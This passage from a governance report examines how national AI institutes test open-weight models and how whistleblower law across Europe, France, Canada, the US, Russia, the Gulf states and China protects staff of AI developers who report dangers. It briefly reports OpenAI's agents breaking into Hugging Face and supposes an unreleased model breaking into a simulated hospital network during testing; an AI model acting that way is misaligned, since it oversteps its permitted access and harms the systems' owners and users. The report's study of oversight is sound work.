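The public mostly uses the developer's own service, which may have filters that the downloaded model lacks. If so, testing the downloaded model overstates how dangerous the product is in ordinary use, though not how dangerous it is when someone runs a private copy to misuse it. Testing the downloaded model can also understate political control. GigaChat's open weights, for example, seem to lack most of the restrictions in Sberbank's service.

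The institutes can also find only the problems they test for. The British tests covered only computer attacks, so a good result would not show whether a model gives patients safe advice. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

### The tester's own government

A foreign institute that is independent of the developer still answers to its own government. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology and restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the institute to evaluate Chinese models.

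The Kimi K3 assessment came out in a week when Washington and Beijing were arguing about whose models other countries should use, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). A poor result for a Chinese model was helpful to Washington.

None of this shows that the measurements are wrong. In 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. In April 2026, it tested V4 Pro and found it cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests, a result an advocate for American AI would not have wanted to publish. The British institute, which has no national champion to defend against DeepSeek, also found V4 Pro behind the leading closed models.

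National interest probably has more influence on which models an institute tests and which results its ministers talk about. The American institute has a mandate to look for faults in Chinese models but no similar mandate for a model from G42, which is a partner of OpenAI.

Open weights offer a partial remedy, because an institute in another country can run the same tests on the same model. A French official who distrusted an American report on Large 4 could request this. Without CAISI's help, the institute could repeat only the public tests, and CAISI keeps some private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. CAISI could share the private tests with a second institute whose government has no stake in the result.

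## Laws and case records on whistleblowing

Outsiders can test a downloaded model, but they still depend on the developer's staff to learn about rejected versions and failed tests. Japan's nuclear regulator similarly depended on an insider's tip at Hamaoka.

Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or wrongdoing learned about through work. Whether people do it depends heavily on what the law allows and what happens to those who report.

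### What a report of danger needs

Suppose an engineer sees an unreleased model break into a simulated hospital network during a test, and her managers decide to release it anyway. To report this safely, she needs a law that covers her and this kind of concern. She also needs a recipient who can act on the information, evidence she can hand over without committing a crime, and a way to earn a living if the company fires her.

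Whistleblowing is harder for an employee of a sole developer. The ministry that receives her report may own shares in the company or use its models. If the army ordered the model, the test result she wants to report may be a state secret. Reporting anonymously does little to protect her in a small company, because if only six people saw the test, her managers have only six people to suspect. If she loses her job, she can't do the same work at another company in the country.

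Even where there are several developers, the law may not cover an employee's concern. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a 2024 open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

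### The effect of having one employer

Some invented numbers show how much a rival employer matters. Suppose the engineer earns €150,000 a year and could earn €90,000 in ordinary software work. She expects to work for ten more years, and thinks that if she reports the test, there is a 30 per cent chance she will be dismissed and then spend six months without a job.

If a domestic rival then hires her at her old salary, dismissal costs her half a year's pay, or €75,000. If there is no rival, she loses the same €75,000 and then €60,000 a year for nine and a half years, a total of €645,000.

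| | Loss if dismissed | Expected loss from reporting |
|---|---|---|
| A rival hires her | €75,000 | 0.3 × 75,000 = €22,500 |
| No rival | €645,000 | 0.3 × 645,000 = €193,500 |

A court award of a year's salary would more than cover her loss in the first case but less than a quarter of it in the second.

Real engineers have more choices than this. A dismissed Mistral engineer could look for work at a foreign company's Paris office. An engineer from abroad who works for Humain or G42 is in a weaker position, because her residence permit usually depends on her job. A Sberbank engineer might have to emigrate, and Russia can restrict foreign travel for people who have had access to state secrets. Even where an employer has rivals, they may not want to hire someone known for reporting an employer.

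### The European directive and the AI Act

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum protections that every member state must write into national law. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who have left the company. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and the information must concern a breach of certain EU rules or conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules. They can report in three ways.

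1. They can tell the company. Any company with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that.
2. They can go to a public authority, with or without telling the company first. The authority also has three months, or six in justified cases.
3. They can go public if they first reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger or a risk of irreversible damage, or that the authority may be colluding with the company.

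The option of going public at once matters a great deal for open-weight models. An employee who reported a serious fault in Large 4 on the first day of its public preview might have had to wait until January for an answer, long after Mistral had published the weights. She could reasonably argue that publishing them risked irreversible damage.

The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can hardly tell who is right. Under the directive, an employee has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that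 it had good grounds. An employment contract cannot waive these rights, so an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused could not block a protected report in the EU.

The AI Act extends these protections to reports about AI models. Article 87 applies the directive to reports of any infringement of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*), and it took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office had opened its reporting channel in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), so for about eight months people could report a breach of the Act without explicit protection.

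The channel suits people who are afraid of their employer. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can use it without giving their names. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox.

Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, give the example of an employee who reports that a systemic-risk model has inadequate cybersecurity. They consider it unclear whether the law covers dangers that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This is a serious gap because a developer's staff may use a new model for months before the public sees it.

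A model's classification also affects employees who report problems with it. If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, failing to test it for dangerous capabilities breaks the AI Act. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, the same failure may break no rule, and an employee who reports it has to rely on national law for protection.

### French law and work for the armed forces

French law gives such an employee more protection. *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (Journal officiel, 2022) protects people who report a threat to the public interest, even if nobody has broken a rule. The signatories of the 2024 letter lacked this protection. A whistleblower in France may also take documents she had lawful access to, and a judge can order her employer to advance her legal costs, or her living costs if reporting has badly damaged her finances.

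French employees increasingly use the country's whistleblowing system. *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the independent authority that advises and protects whistleblowers, records 71 requests in 2017, 519 in 2024 and 929 in 2025. The authorities designated to receive reports include the data-protection regulator and the national cybersecurity agency, but none specialises in AI. A Mistral employee can report directly to the EU AI Office, because French law recognises EU bodies as recipients.

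These protections are weaker for military work, and Mistral develops models with the French defence ministry's AI agency. The AI Act does not apply to systems made solely for military use, so a fault in one would not breach the Act. The directive leaves national security and classified information to the member states, but it does cover breaches of EU rules on defence tenders. An employee would therefore be safer reporting that officials had rigged a contract for a military model than reporting that the model was dangerous.

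French law excludes defence secrets from whistleblower protection. If the information is not secret but publishing it would harm national defence, the employee must report it to an authority and wait for the deadline to pass before publishing it, even if the danger is urgent or the authority is colluding.

Suppose she finds that a model reveals confidential files when a user types an unusual prompt. If the tax office uses the model, she can tell the AI Office and, in an emergency, a newspaper. If the army uses a version whose test results are classified, telling either may be a crime. The official list of recipients includes two armed-forces inspectorates, but both belong to the ministry that is Mistral's customer. In its previous report, the Défenseur des droits asked the government to create a special channel for national security and defence secrecy, and in June 2026 it called its earlier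 recommendations more relevant than ever.

### Canada

Canada protects its public servants much better than it does Cohere's engineers. The Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act, in force since 2007, lets federal employees report wrongdoing to an independent commissioner, including acts that create a substantial and specific danger to people's life, health or safety. The Act also covers state-owned Crown corporations, but a minority public stake would not make Cohere one.

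Private employees can use the Act only to report wrongdoing in the public sector. A Cohere engineer could tell the commissioner that an official had ignored a failed safety test. But the commissioner has to stop any part of an investigation that requires information from outside the public sector, and Cohere would hold most of the evidence.

Section 425.1 of the Criminal Code is the main federal protection for employees who report wrongdoing by the company itself. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to punish or threaten an employee for reporting an offence to someone who enforces the law. The section does not protect someone who goes to a journalist, and it applies only if the employee believes the company has committed an offence or is committing one. It therefore does not protect an engineer who expects a lawful release to cause harm. A prosecutor must also prove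 the employer's intent beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the European directive puts the burden of proof on the employer.

### Russia, the Gulf states and China

Each of these countries gives some protection to people who report wrongdoing, mostly when they report it privately to the state, but going public is much more dangerous.

Russian law forbids officials to persecute citizens for sending complaints to state bodies, and it promises protection to civil servants who report attempts to bribe them. Russia has no general whistleblower law for company employees. An engineer who took a concern about GigaChat abroad could face prison as well as dismissal. Since 2022, Russians have risked up to eight years in prison for confidential cooperation with a foreign organisation against the country's security, and prosecutors have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as such cooperation.

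In the Emirates, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre adopted whistleblower regulations in 2024 for companies in its jurisdiction. But the federal law on rumours and cybercrime sets a penalty of at least a year in prison for publishing false or misleading news online, or news that contradicts an official announcement. If the government had announced that a G42 model was safe, an employee who posted evidence to the contrary would be taking a serious risk even if she was right.

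Saudi Arabia adopted a law in 2024 to protect whistleblowers and witnesses in criminal cases, for example by hiding their identities. The law would help someone who reported bribery at Humain more than someone who reported an unsafe but lawful model. The kingdom's counter-terrorism law punishes describing the king or the crown prince in a way that offends religion or justice with five to ten years in prison. The Crown Prince chairs Humain, so public criticism of the company's management can come close to criticism of him.

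China's central government has gone further on paper. In 2019, the State Council called for whistleblower systems that would reward and strictly protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. Those risks could include a dangerous AI model, but the call was an instruction to officials and gave employees no right they could enforce in court. The authorities can also treat a warning as a rumour. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, later identified as Covid-19. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of the disease.

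| Developer | A likely official recipient | The recipient's ties to the developer | A legal danger in going public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | EU AI Office | The Commission promotes European AI | Defence secrecy |
| Cohere | Police, or a regulator if an existing law applies | Federal ministers promote the company | A lawsuit over confidentiality |
| Sberbank | Digital ministry | The government owns most of the bank | Secrecy laws and the ban on confidential foreign cooperation |
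| G42 | Federal or Abu Dhabi authorities | G42's chair is the national security adviser | The law on rumours |
| Humain | Prosecutors, or the data authority SDAIA | The Crown Prince chairs both SDAIA and Humain | The law on insulting the Crown Prince |
| DeepSeek | Cyberspace Administration | State investors own just under 5 per cent of DeepSeek | Secrecy and rumour offences |

### The United States

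California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the danger is illegal. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a salesperson who saw the hospital test would have to rely on other laws.

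Congress has several bills on AI whistleblowing, but no federal law is written specifically for AI workers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would bar employers from punishing people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no step after the bill's introduction and referral to that committee on 15 May 2025.

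Two newer proposals would cover some of the same people. In October 2026, three House members introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers among the current and former staff of any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). A Senate bill to expand protection for government contractors' employees was on the House floor schedule on 30 November, according to Newsroom America. It could matter to developers that supply the Pentagon.

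### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

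OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the researchers had done.

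By then, the researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

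Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control information about security flaws, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. It would help to see the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons. If those employees received only warnings, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

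Conditions for speaking out were about as good as they get in this industry. Several of OpenAI's American rivals employ people with the researchers' skills, and newspapers covered the dispute. In late August, before the dismissals became public, METR had published a detailed report on the break-in. The researchers still lost their jobs. They fear that how OpenAI has communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

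European law might not have protected them either. An employee who tells a private evaluator such as METR about a danger has not necessarily made a protected report, because the evaluator is neither a company's internal reporting channel nor a public authority. Lawmakers could fix this by naming approved evaluators as recipients of protected reports. The change would matter more at a sole developer, where an evaluator may be the only outside expert who talks to the staff.

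### What silence would mean

Finding no public warnings from staff at Mistral, Cohere, G42, Humain, Sberbank or DeepSeek would be reassuring only to the extent that those staff would be likely to speak up if something were wrong.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of developers have a serious hidden safety problem, and that staff never raise false alarms. In a country where employees can speak safely, there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody makes such a problem public. Where they risk prison, the chance is 5 per cent. After a period of silence, the probability that a developer has a problem is:

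- where staff can speak safely, (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15 per cent
- where staff risk prison, (0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7) ≈ 29 per cent

An absence of complaints halves the suspicion in the first country and barely changes it in the second. For the same reason, a simple count of public complaints would make OpenAI look more dangerous than a company whose staff are too frightened to complain.

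Silence can also have harmless causes. Managers may have fixed the problem after a warning, or an employee may have written to the AI Office, which keeps reports confidential.

Insiders sometimes speak out even in China. In July 2025, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models alleged on the code-sharing site GitHub that the team had passed off other companies' models as its own. Huawei had already denied copying. Outsiders could partly check the allegation by comparing the models' parameters. That method would not help them check an anonymous claim that managers had ignored a failed safety test.

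### Comparing the remedies

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock, proposes that employees be able to report risks to public safety or national security to appropriate government offices without fear of retaliation. This is a good rule where the government has no stake in the developer. If the government owns the company, it first has to find an office to receive reports that doesn't answer to the minister who manages its shares.

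An ombudsman, a court or a parliamentary committee could be that office. It would need the power to demand the company's records and engineers who understand the report. Otherwise, it could only pass the report back to the ministry. Canada could do this fairly cheaply by letting its existing commissioner investigate AI developers and hire a few specialists. In Saudi Arabia, a new office would change little if the Crown Prince appointed its head.

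Anyone who receives a report about secret work also needs a security clearance. In France, intelligence officers can already report illegal surveillance to an independent commission. A similar body could receive reports from Mistral staff who work on military models, inspect the classified tests and tell a small group of legislators what it found. The public would learn very little, but some people outside the defence ministry would know the findings. Such inspectors also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate American government departments from within.

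A whistleblower can avoid the owning ministry by reporting abroad, as Wirecard's insider did when he took his documents to a British newspaper. For developers that offer their models in Europe, the EU AI Office is the obvious recipient. But Koivula and Koch explain that the EU's whistleblowing directive protects people whose working relationship comes under EU law. A Cohere engineer in Berlin would therefore be protected, while a colleague in Toronto with a Canadian contract would not be protected for sending the same report. Canada could close this gap by recognising the AI Office as a lawful recipient. A foreign authority may also have a national interest in embarrassing the company, so it should check a report before acting on it.

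Financial support most directly addresses the problem of having only one employer. The Défenseur des droits wants a support fund for whistleblowers, and asks the government to examine whether those forced to resign by reprisals could get unemployment benefit. In the example above, the engineer would receive €180,000 if a fund made up her lost salary for three years after she found other work. Supporting 20 such people would cost €3.6 million, about an eighth of one per cent of what Mistral raised in September. The developer could pay for the fund through a fixed levy, as long as it had no say in who received the money.

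A reward could pay a whistleblower more than a fund would. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and its programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010, according to Koivula and Koch. Rewards drawn from fines work less well for AI safety, because a warning that prevents a disaster may not lead to a fine. A share of Mistral's maximum fine of about €26 million would still be a lot of money for an engineer. But French law protects only people who report without direct financial reward, so France would have to change its definition of a whistleblower before offering one.

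For France and Canada, the best first step seems to be an outside recipient with technical staff, followed quickly by a support fund, since few people will report concerns if doing so may end their careers. Staff in Russia have fewer options. A Sberbank engineer who wanted to send evidence to a foreign institute would be safer leaving the country first, but the police might still question her relatives and former colleagues.
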